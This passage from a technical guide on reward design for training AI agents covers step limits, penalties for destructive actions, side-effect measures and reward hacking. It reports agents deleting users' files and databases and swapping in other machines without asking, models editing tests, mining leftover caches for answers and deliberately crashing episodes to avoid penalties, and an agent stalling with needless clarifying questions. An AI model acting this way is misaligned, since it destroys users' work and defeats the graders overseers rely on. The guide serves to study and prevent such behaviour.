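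The exact rule can also flag a sensible check as a loop. If the agent reads record 57, overwrites the email address by mistake, restores it and reads the record again to check the repair, the last observation matches the first. Clearing the list of earlier calls after every change would solve this, but the detector would then miss an agent that repeatedly merges and splits the same pair. The potential from the previous section already gives that cycle no net reward, so it works well with a detector that clears its list.

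Training against loops also reduced worthwhile repeats. Chen and colleagues tested 80 points at which an earlier repeat had returned something new, so trying again was reasonable. The untrained model repeated the call 51.7% of the time and the preference-trained model 36.1%. At looping points, the rate fell from 16.5% to 8.3%. The trained model still distinguished the two situations but repeated calls less often in both. A designer whose tools often need polling should measure worthwhile repeats separately from loops.

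### Scoring an episode that reaches the step limit

An episode that ends at the step limit should get the same score as one that the agent ends itself with the same final state. If the agent has merged eight customer pairs but hasn't written a report, the gate rule gives 0.64 in either case. A penalty for reaching the limit would reward agents for calling the finish tool at step 39, which doesn't improve the result for the user. The log should still record why the episode ended and how many loops it contained.

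If the step limit is part of the task, the agent should know how many steps remain. Otherwise the same half-finished table may have a high or low expected reward depending on the number of steps left, which the agent can't observe.

When training uses a critic, the developer also has to choose what future reward to assume at the step limit. In the customer task, no reward can follow step 40, so the estimate should be 0. *VAGEN* also uses 0 at its final turn. But if the limit exists only to save computing time, the agent could have continued. Adding the critic's estimate for the state where the episode stopped then keeps training from treating a promising position as worthless.

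Ending an episode as soon as the agent gets stuck saves some steps but may lower the success rate. When Chen and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-8B, steps per task fell from 15.00 to 13.08 and success fell from 25.1% to 21.7%. The difference is about ten tasks out of 300 in a single run, so some of it may be chance. But without the automatic stop, about 15% of Qwen3-8B's looping episodes ended in success, compared with 52% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stopping automatically could therefore prevent many more successes with a stronger model.

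## Penalties for destructive actions

Deleting a customer's only record can do lasting harm, while rereading a page of the customer table only wastes a few tokens. In July 2026, several users of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, reported losses of this kind. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac to a forced-delete command. The developer Bruno Lemos lost the contents of a live database when the agent ran "destructive integration tests" on it. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), the file deletions usually happened when the agent tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, at a temporary folder and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. In most cases, the user had given the agent full access to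 the computer without a sandbox.

Training can discourage such actions only if the grader notices them and the penalty outweighs whatever the agent gains.

### Finding the damage

The simplest detector searches the agent's tool calls for dangerous commands. It can check a command before it runs and block it, and it also catches attempts that fail. However, it can miss a dangerous command that the agent writes in an unexpected way. In *The Agentic Blast Radius*, Vaughan describes a July 2026 update to OpenAI's coding tool Codex that added variants such as `rm -f -r` to a list that already covered `rm -rf`. He points out that no list can anticipate every way to write a deletion. For example, the tests that emptied Lemos's database may not have looked like a deletion.

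A more reliable method compares the environment before and after the episode. Let $D$ be the set of all differences between the two states, and $P$ the set of changes that the task permits. The damage is everything in $D$ that isn't in $P$:

$$\text{damage} = D \setminus P$$

In the customer task, $P$ contains the removal of one record from each true pair, the fields that the surviving record takes over, and the new report. Changing the email address in record 57 counts as damage, no matter which tool the agent uses.

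AppWorld, an environment of nine simulated apps such as Gmail, Venmo and Amazon, fails agents that make changes the user didn't ask for. According to *ProST* (2025), its database has 101 tables with about 370,000 rows, and the grader checks the final state against hand-written assertions that must all pass. Some assertions require the changes the user asked for, and others require that nothing else changed. AppWorld's designers call a violation of the second kind "collateral damage". For example, an agent that paid the right friend on Venmo but also deleted an unrelated email would fail.

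The comparison misses anything outside the snapshot, such as a message that has already left the system. It also misses damage that the agent repaired before the end, unless the grader takes a snapshot after every step. The comparison also depends on $P$ being correct. If the database updates a "last opened" date whenever the agent reads a record, and the designer forgot to permit that change, every episode in which the agent reads a record looks destructive. When a user or another agent works in the same files, $D$ includes their changes too, so the environment has to log who made each change.

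A grader's list of permitted changes should name particular objects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an internal case in which a user authorised the deletion of virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The agent, Sol, couldn't find them, so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed running processes and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 may have been lost. A grader that allowed the agent to clear any three machines would have passed that episode.

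A grader can also test whether the agent could undo a change. It copies the environment after the action, tries to restore the earlier state with the tools available, and compares the result with the original. The attempt can fail even when restoring is possible, and a change may do harm before it is undone. The test's outcome also depends on the user's precautions. Another Sol user, Joey Kudish, recovered his files only because he had backups.

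| Behaviour | Matching delete calls | Comparing start and end | Testing whether the agent could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges ten pairs by hand, deleting ten leftover records | ten false alarms | correctly ignored | ten false alarms |
| Permanently deletes a sound record | found | found | found |
| Overwrites the email address in record 57 | missed | found | missed, since the agent can retype the old address |
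| Overwrites the address, then restores it | missed | missed | missed |

The state comparison is the best of these for deciding whether damage occurred. The undo test is more useful for deciding how serious the damage is, and so how large the penalty should be.

### How large the penalty must be

Some destructive actions help the agent succeed. For example, an agent whose program has run out of disk space could delete the user's files to make room. Suppose a shortcut like this raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, success is worth 1, and the grader detects the damage half the time. With a penalty of $K$ for detected damage, the shortcut earns $0.8 - 0.5K$ on average and the careful approach earns 0.5. The careful approach is better if

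$$K > \frac{0.8-0.5}{0.5} = 0.6$$

In general, the penalty must exceed the gain in expected reward divided by the probability of detection. For a gain of 0.3, the penalty must exceed 0.3 if the grader detects every case, and 3 if it detects one in ten.

A designer can also use a gate, end the episode when the grader detects damage, or limit how often damage may occur. The next table applies each rule to the shortcut, assuming detection doesn't depend on whether the agent succeeds.

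| Rule | Average reward for the shortcut | When the careful approach earns more |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract $K$, negative rewards allowed | $0.8-0.5K$ | $K$ above 0.6 |
| Subtract $K$, reward clamped at 0 | $0.8-0.4K$, for $K$ up to 1 | $K$ above 0.75 |
| Gate | 0.4 | detection above 37.5% |
| End the episode with a reward of 0 | 0.4 | detection above 37.5% |
| Limit with an adjustable penalty $\lambda$ | $0.8-0.5\lambda$ | once training has raised $\lambda$ above 0.6 |

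Clamping raises the threshold because a failed episode has no reward left to lose. A subtracted penalty can always be made larger, but a gate can remove at most the reward the agent would have earned, so it stops deterring the shortcut once the detection rate falls below 37.5%.

Ending the episode after a destructive action prevents further damage, which matters if the environment is connected to real systems. But the agent then gets no practice repairing or reporting its mistake. If there is also a penalty per step and no finish tool, an agent that is unlikely to succeed can avoid the remaining step penalties by deleting something to end the episode.

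The deletions of home folders were accidents that gained the agent nothing. A penalty can prevent such accidents by making it worthwhile to check first. Suppose that looking up a record before deleting it lowers the chance of a wrong deletion from 1% to 0. If every wrong deletion is detected and incurs a penalty $K$, the lookup reduces the expected penalty by $0.01K$. If the lookup takes one step and each step reduces the reward by 0.02, $K$ must exceed 2 for the lookup to be worthwhile.

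Very large penalties cause trouble in GRPO, however. Suppose a group has three successes, four harmless failures and one failure with a destructive action:

| Episode | Reward | Advantage with $K=0.6$ | Advantage with $K=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success (3 episodes) | 1 | +1.22 | +0.54 |
| Harmless failure (4) | 0 | −0.52 | +0.25 |
| Destructive failure (1) | $-K$ | −1.57 | −2.62 |

Training with the larger penalty makes harmless failures more likely, including any where the agent did nothing. Better detection avoids this by allowing a smaller penalty.

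### A constraint with its own budget

A designer who doesn't want to guess the penalty can choose an acceptable rate of damage and let training find the penalty. The framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process. The agent maximises its expected reward $R$ while keeping its expected cost $C$, here the number of detected destructive actions per episode, within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

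The usual method trains the agent on $R-\lambda C$ and adjusts $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, after each batch of episodes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\bar{C}-d)\right)$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average cost in the batch and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.

An agent that always takes the shortcut above has an average detected cost of 0.5. With a budget of 0.01, $\eta = 0.1$ and a penalty $\lambda$ that starts at 0, $\lambda$ rises by 0.049 per update and passes 0.6 at the 13th update. If the agent then gave up the shortcut entirely, $\lambda$ would fall by 0.001 per update, and within 40 updates taking the shortcut would again give a higher net reward than avoiding it. Real agents change more gradually, but the penalty and the damage rate can still oscillate.

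The budget covers only detected damage. If the grader detects half of all destructive actions, the true rate can be twice the budget. The budget is also an average, so 99 clean episodes can offset one in which the agent deletes a whole database, unless the budget limits lost records instead of actions. For damage that should never happen, removing the agent's permission to cause it is safer than any of these rewards.

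### Measuring side effects without a list

All these rules require someone to specify which changes are acceptable. Some researchers have looked for a general definition of harm that would also cover changes nobody thought to list.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed one in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). They penalise an agent for making other states harder to reach. Let $N_\pi(x;s)$ be the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from state $x$ to state $s$. The reachability of $s$ from $x$ is

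$$R(x;s)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;s)}\right]$$

where the discount $\gamma_r$ makes distant states count as less reachable. As $\gamma_r$ approaches 1, this becomes the probability of ever getting there. The penalty compares the agent's current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$ and averages the losses over all states:

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\max\left(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\right)$$

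The designer subtracts a multiple of $d$ from the reward.

The choice of baseline mattered a great deal in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be irreversible. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids both problems, but the comparison has to include future effects to catch delayed damage, such as a deletion scheduled for midnight.

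The formula also gives every state the same weight, so it can penalise necessary deletions much more heavily than harmful ones that come later. In a simplified customer table, states differ only in which records exist, and nobody can restore a deleted record. Each deletion then makes half of the remaining states unreachable. With $\gamma_r$ at 1, the penalty is 0.5 for the first deletion, 0.25 for the second and 0.125 for the third. If the task requires ten deletions, their penalties total 0.999, and deleting a sound record after that adds only about 0.0005.

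Turner and colleagues' alternative, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), measures changes in what the agent could still achieve. The designer supplies extra reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_N$, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most discounted reward the agent could collect under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. With $a_0$ as the baseline action, usually doing nothing, the agent trains on

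$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}$$

The method penalises gains as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't stop an agent from disabling its off switch, because doing so keeps the agent's options open. However, the method also penalises useful gains, such as recovering a customer's missing phone number.

The extra reward functions can be unrelated to anything the user cares about. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, reports that randomly generated ones were enough to produce cautious but effective behaviour in grid worlds, and that variants of the method compared favourably with a reachability penalty. Turner and colleagues got similar results with a single random reward function in SafeLife, a larger grid world based on Conway's Game of Life.

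Both methods need estimates of what the agent could do from each state, which are far harder to get for a computer full of files than for a small grid. The designer also has to set the penalty's strength. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the $Q$-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts $\lambda$ during operation, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

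For the customer table, the designer could choose 80 extra reward functions, each equal to 1 while one particular sound record is correct. Merging true pairs would then incur no penalty, and each lost record would incur a penalty of at least $\lambda/80$. But choosing these functions requires listing what the agent must protect, and a state comparison can check such a list without estimating any $Q$-values. The comparison is therefore better in software environments with a readable database. The general measures are more relevant where nobody can write the list.

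### OpenAI's simulated user

OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits by the user. According to the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the company added a second model to the training environment to play the user and make conflicting edits while the agent worked. The agent received a reward if it didn't revert them. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training, together with new instructions in the Codex tool to ask the user about conflicts.

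OpenAI measures the result with an evaluation of how well a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The scores come from the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the GPT-5.6 card:

| Model | Destructive-action avoidance (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
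| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90, later 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 |

The rise is consistent with the training having worked, but the models also differ in many other ways. OpenAI says the evaluations before GPT-5.6 used extra prompts that urged caution. GPT-5.6 was trained to do without them, so Sol's lower score may partly reflect the missing prompts.

The GPT-5.6 card also has a stricter measure that requires the model to complete a difficult task without overwriting protected data. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44. Only about half of the runs that avoided damage also produced correct work, which the avoidance score alone doesn't measure.

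In simulations of OpenAI's internal coding work, Sol took what the company calls severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. These are actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence was partly responsible, especially at the highest reasoning settings.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, where every task had a safe solution. The older model, Sol, took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases and Astra in 0.0%. When the models also received a policy on when to ask for approval, Sol's rate fell to 0.0%, matching Astra's. Even with the policy, Sol caused some kind of unintended outcome, such as a data leak, in 8.0% of cases and Astra in 3.0%.

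OpenAI also compared the two models on 54,218 tasks taken from its staff's coding sessions. Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or above (0.135%) and Astra 34 (0.063%). The gap is too large to be chance, but the flags also cover behaviour other than deletion. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, and Sol's did in 2.8%. The reduction was similar, at about 57%, when tasks where either model showed such signs were left out, though a model might suspect a test without writing it down. OpenAI changed everything from the pretraining data to the grading of reinforcement learning between the two models, so these results don't isolate the effect of any one penalty.

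### Anthropic's resampling test

Destructive actions are so rare in ordinary work that a random sample of sessions would contain few of them. For its Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic therefore searched internal sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, for cases in which a model had deleted files, killed jobs or used forceful Git operations without explicit permission. It cut off each transcript just before the destructive action, had Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each generate only the next action, and had a language model judge whether that action was destructive.

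Transcripts from Opus 4.6 sessions might favour Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had selected them for Opus's mistakes. Anthropic therefore also used transcripts from Mythos Preview sessions. Mythos Preview was less destructive on both sets, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the set. According to *Claude Code*, an unofficial guide to the card, the chart shows roughly 40–48% for Opus 4.6 and 15–25% for Mythos Preview.

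All the rates were below 50%, so even at these points the models usually did something else. The test compares models at dangerous moments but doesn't measure how often such moments arise. It also covers only one action, so it misses an agent that looks around first and deletes the files two steps later. Still, checking each new version of an agent against a stored set of such transcripts takes few resources.

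Anthropic's other test on the card also counts excessive caution as a failure. The agent must finish a difficult task under time pressure, with nobody to ask, while another model simulates the results of its tool calls. The agent fails if it takes a destructive action or gives up without looking for a safe alternative. Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of runs and ineffective in another 0.5%, the best result of the models tested.

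Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, still sometimes takes destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that the model recognises these actions as transgressive while taking them. In such cases, teaching a model what counts as harm won't be enough, and the penalty has to outweigh the reward for finishing the task.

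### Rewarding care, and tasks that require deletion

OpenAI rewarded its agents for preserving the user's edits, whereas most of the rules above penalise damage. The two approaches are often equivalent. If every episode contains a conflicting edit, a bonus of 0.3 for preserving it differs from a penalty of 0.3 for reverting it only by a constant, which GRPO cancels when it subtracts the group's mean reward.

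The choice between a penalty and a bonus matters when some agents never reach the conflict. Suppose the simulated user edits a file at step 10. An agent that quits at step 5 avoids any risk of a penalty. A bonus for reaching the edit and preserving it gives agents a reason to continue. But if the grader only checks whether the user's work is intact at the end, an idle agent also earns the bonus. The safest version rewards preserving the user's work only when the agent also completes the task, as in OpenAI's combined measure.

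Rewarding visible signs of caution is riskier. An agent that earns 0.05 for every backup can spend its remaining steps making backups, and one that earns a bonus for asking permission can ask repeatedly. The GPT-5.6 card includes an evaluation for agents that avoid work by requesting unnecessary confirmation.

Both approaches can teach an agent never to delete anything, much as an agent at Cursor learned to stop editing. OpenAI's results on a related skill suggest why training needs tasks that require deletion. In long coding sessions, the GPT-5.5 card tests whether a model can undo its own changes while keeping the user's:

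| Model | Perfect reversion | User's work preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex was much better than its predecessor at avoiding destructive actions, but it almost never managed a perfect reversion. It also preserved less of the user's work, so excessive caution can't fully explain the failures. It seems to have had trouble telling its own changes from the user's. OpenAI then trained its agents to revert their own changes while protecting simulated user work, and GPT-5.5 did best on avoidance, perfect reversion and preserving user work. Training an agent to revert its own changes therefore doesn't have to make it more destructive.

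The number of deletion tasks needed depends on the penalty. Suppose a share $m$ of tasks requires deletion, and an agent that never deletes succeeds at all the others. A second agent also succeeds at 90% of the deletion tasks, but deletes something it shouldn't in 5% of all episodes. If the grader detects every wrong deletion, the second agent earns more when

$$0.9m > 0.05K$$

With a penalty of 0.6, the agent does better by refusing to delete unless deletion tasks make up more than 3.3% of the mix. A penalty of 5 raises that threshold to 28%.

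Designers can build these tasks in matched pairs. In one version of the customer table, a faulty import has left ten test records that the agent must delete. In the other, the same ten records each have a note identifying a real customer. An agent that always deletes the records gets half the tasks right, as does one that never deletes them, so an agent has to read the notes to do better.

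## How agents exploit graders and dodge penalties

Reward hacking, or a reward exploit, occurs when an agent earns a high score or avoids a low one without doing the work that the score should measure. For example, if some deletions carry a penalty, an agent may never delete anything, which the reward favours but the designer doesn't want. Many exploits, which training reinforces, start from the same faults that cause unintended grading errors.

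Exploits differ in which part of the scoring they use:

| Part of the scoring | How an agent could exploit it in the customer task |
|---|---|
| A test too weak to require the work | The grader looks for records with identical names, so the agent changes one letter in each duplicate |
| Answers or grading files within reach | The agent finds the list of true pairs in a backup folder |
| Partial credit | Every training table has ten duplicate pairs, so the agent writes "90" and stops |
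| Rules about which episodes count | The trainer discards crashed episodes, so the agent crashes those that are going badly |

### Weak tests and reachable answers

Coding agents provide most of the evidence, because their graders are usually test files that the agent can read and run. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found four ways models passed tests that no honest solution could pass. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that returned the expected answer when it recognised a particular test, behaved differently on successive calls, or returned values that counted as equal to anything.

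An instruction not to modify the tests rules out only one kind of exploit. On one set of tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their exploits, so write-protecting the files would have stopped most of them. GPT-5 and o3, however, used each of four exploit methods more than 14% of the time. An agent can also interfere with the measurement. In 2025, METR reported that o3 had altered a time function to trick the scoring software, according to Zhong and colleagues.

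An environment can still contain answers that its designer thinks are gone. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks built by deleting a feature from a working program. The model has to reimplement the feature, and the program's existing tests provide the reward. In one task, the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out its file format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface.

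This was an exploit because the task was supposed to teach the model to write the missing code, though a human programmer who did the same at work might deserve praise. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, and Cursor says that creating tasks on a large scale can cause unexpected exploits of this kind.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that several frontier models also tended to obtain the answers to hard problems instead of deriving them. The researchers ran candidate tasks repeatedly, used the variation in reward to identify the hard ones, and then examined the trajectories. Some models identified the environment as a sandboxed benchmark and kept exploiting it.

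Zhong and colleagues found the opposite relationship, with models cheating more often on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier. The two results may be compatible. A model that understands the program well can cheat more easily when a task has no honest solution, while looking for the answer becomes more attractive when an honest solution exists but is hard to find.

### Credit without completion

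Partial credit lets an agent earn reward from the easy part of a task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a racing-game boat that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. Similarly, an agent could repeatedly merge and split the same two customer records to collect milestone rewards.

An agent doesn't need to repeat anything if one check is cheap to pass. Under the gate rule with weights of 0.8 for the pairs and 0.2 for the report, an agent that has learned to write "90" earns 0.20 in two steps. If each step costs 0.02, that leaves 0.16. A full attempt takes 17 steps and costs 0.34. Suppose it has a chance $p$ of a perfect result and otherwise earns only the 0.2 for the report. It beats the guess only if

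$$0.2 + 0.8p - 0.34 > 0.16$$

or $p > 0.375$. A model that succeeds less often than that gets more reward by guessing. Varying the number of duplicates between tables removes most of the guess's value, and so does withholding credit for the report until the agent has merged some pairs.

### How Cursor's agent avoided bad scores

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on real user sessions. It releases a version of the model, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and checks the result against its test suites. Each cycle takes about five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two ways the model learned to avoid negative rewards.

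Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. Cursor's training system originally discarded examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for them. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and treating them as negative examples.

Training can teach a behaviour while discarding examples of it, probably by discouraging the alternatives. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task earns +1 for success and −1 for failure, and succeeds 20% of the time. Its average reward is −0.6, so training tends to make valid calls on such tasks less probable. The lost probability has to go to other actions, and no update ever makes the broken call less probable. Plain GRPO would weaken this effect, because the advantages of the scored attempts at a task always add up to zero.

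In the second exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never scored asking too many questions lower than editing. The share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

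A simplified reward shows why the habit of asking questions grew. If a good edit earns +1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, asking has the higher expected reward whenever the edit has less than a 50% chance of being good. A 0.1 penalty for each question lowers that threshold only to 45%. A better reward would also depend on what happens after the user answers, so that a question earns credit if it leads to a good edit but not if it only adds a delay.

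Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make exploits harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, while a user whose program still doesn't work will complain. But neither of these exploits showed up as a low reward, and Cursor needed a separate count of edits to detect the one involving questions. That count also helps in interpreting Cursor's results for Composer 1.5, where the measure of whether the agent's edits stay in the codebase rose by 2.28%, because an agent could also improve such a measure by attempting only safe edits.

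### How often models exploit a grader

Exploits are hard to count in ordinary benchmarks because you can't tell from a pass how the agent got it. Zhong and colleagues therefore took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, and changed the tests to contradict the instructions. In the "one-off" version, a single expected value is wrong, and in the "conflicting" version, two tests require incompatible results. They told the agent to put the specification first and to stop if the tests were faulty, so every pass is an exploit.

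For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers also checked that neither the original correct change nor an empty one passed. The table compares their results with those from two other tests.

| Test | Model | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| *ImpossibleBench*, 349 SWE-bench tasks, one-off | GPT-5 | 76% |
| The same tasks, conflicting | GPT-5 | 54% |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% |
| | o3 | 49% |
| *ImpossibleBench*, 103 LiveCodeBench problems, one-off | GPT-5 | 2.9% |
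| *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tasks with tools | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% |
| | GPT-4o | 0.9% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0% |
| Vaid's agents working alone, problems with a faulty test | GPT-5.6 Luna | 7% |

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports much lower cheating rates than the impossible SWE-bench tasks, probably because agents can complete its tasks without cheating. The Claude models that never exploited it also completed 86–88% of its tasks, more than GPT-4o (79.5%). Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. None of these rates shows how often models cheat in everyday use. A model can pass an impossible task only by cheating, which is true of few real tasks.

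The rate of exploitation can also change within an episode. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play a series of text games and kept the earlier games in context. Researchers could detect exploits automatically. Three models exploited the games, often only after several wins and losses, and once a model had used an exploit, it almost always did so again. Two other models never found or used an exploit in this set-up. A test that stops after one short game could therefore miss the behaviour.

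Even a rare exploit can matter in training. If a model exploits the grader in 1% of attempts, about 8% of GRPO groups of eight will contain at least one exploit. When the other seven attempts fail, the exploit gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as an honest success would get. On tasks that the model can't yet solve, the exploit may be the only behaviour that training reinforces.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports such growth. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks led to exploits in all four models tested. Prohibiting exploits in the prompt delayed and reduced them but didn't prevent them. Exploits also emerged when the prompt never mentioned reward hacking and the models had learned about the test environment from synthetic documents in earlier training.

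### Cheating that spreads

An exploit in one task can affect what agents do in others. In 2024, Denison and colleagues showed that models trained in simple environments with exploitable rewards went on to exploit more complex ones, according to Zhong and colleagues. The models sometimes rewrote their own reward function and tried to avoid detection.

Exploits can also spread without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem from *ImpossibleBench* with one faulty test. The instructions forbade bypassing the test and told the agent to write "ABORT" and explain why if it couldn't complete the task. Some agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, in which code that passed the visible tests was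 marked as accepted.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, with a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But the effect of an accepted cheat is far too large to be chance, and it appeared in every OpenAI model tested. Claude Opus 5.5, the exception, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The ranking of models may depend on the set-up, since Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied exploits from teammates' code far more often than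 GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat the accepted label as permission, or the cheat may show them how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. Both probably contribute. The label matters, because copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But 68% is still a high rate for code that the agents knew had been rejected.

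Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record to test whether cheating carried over. In the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The effect seems to depend mostly on what is in the agent's context. The agents' weights didn't change, so the experiment can't show whether training on such episodes would make the habit permanent.

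In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The record in these networks had no accepted labels. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, which is another sign that the behaviour doesn't always carry over.

An agent in one training episode normally can't see what happened in another. But if a reset leaves files behind, the next agent may find a working exploit in them.

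### Can a reward be free of exploits?

Skalse and colleagues gave the problem a formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average total reward of policy $\pi$ under the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, and $J_2(\pi)$ its average under the proxy that the grader computes. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

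Switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the score but makes the result worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as cleaning a room is all or nothing. The robot can then raise its proxy reward only by cleaning more of the rewarded rooms, and skipping the kitchen can at most cancel the owner's gain.

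That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 under both rewards. One that always cleans the kitchen scores 1 under the owner's reward and 0 under the proxy. The proxy therefore gives the higher score to the robot that does less. This is the relevant case for language models, which choose their words at random according to probabilities.

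Under the theorem, if the agent can use any random policy, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same value. Neither kind of proxy is a useful simplification of the true reward.

The argument is short for an agent that can pick at random between two policies at the start of an episode. Suppose the true reward and the proxy are unhackable and neither is constant. Take a policy that is best under both and one that is worst under both, and rescale the rewards so that these policies are worth 1 and 0. Suppose a third policy is worth 0.6 under the true reward and 0.4 under the proxy. An agent that flips a coin between the best and worst policies averages 0.5 under both. The true reward ranks the third policy above the coin flip and the proxy ranks it below, so the rewards are hackable, which contradicts the assumption. Unhackable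 rewards must therefore give every policy the same value after rescaling. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to agents that choose afresh at each step, and show that it still holds for policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy or nearly deterministic.

Useful unhackable proxies exist when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition that Skalse and colleagues gave for their existence. The original condition required only two policies that behave differently. But with just two policies, a second reward can only rank them the same way as the first, reverse them or tie them, so no unhackable proxy can be both informative and different. The corrected condition requires that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, don't all lie on one line.

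The theorem shows only that a harmful pair of policies exists. Training may not move from one to the other, and the two may differ only slightly in true reward. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts an outcome as reward hacking only if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the policy training started from. If training raises honest success on the customer table from 20% to 60% but the agent also learns an occasional exploit, the proxy is hackable under the strict definition, but the result isn't reward hacking under the looser one.

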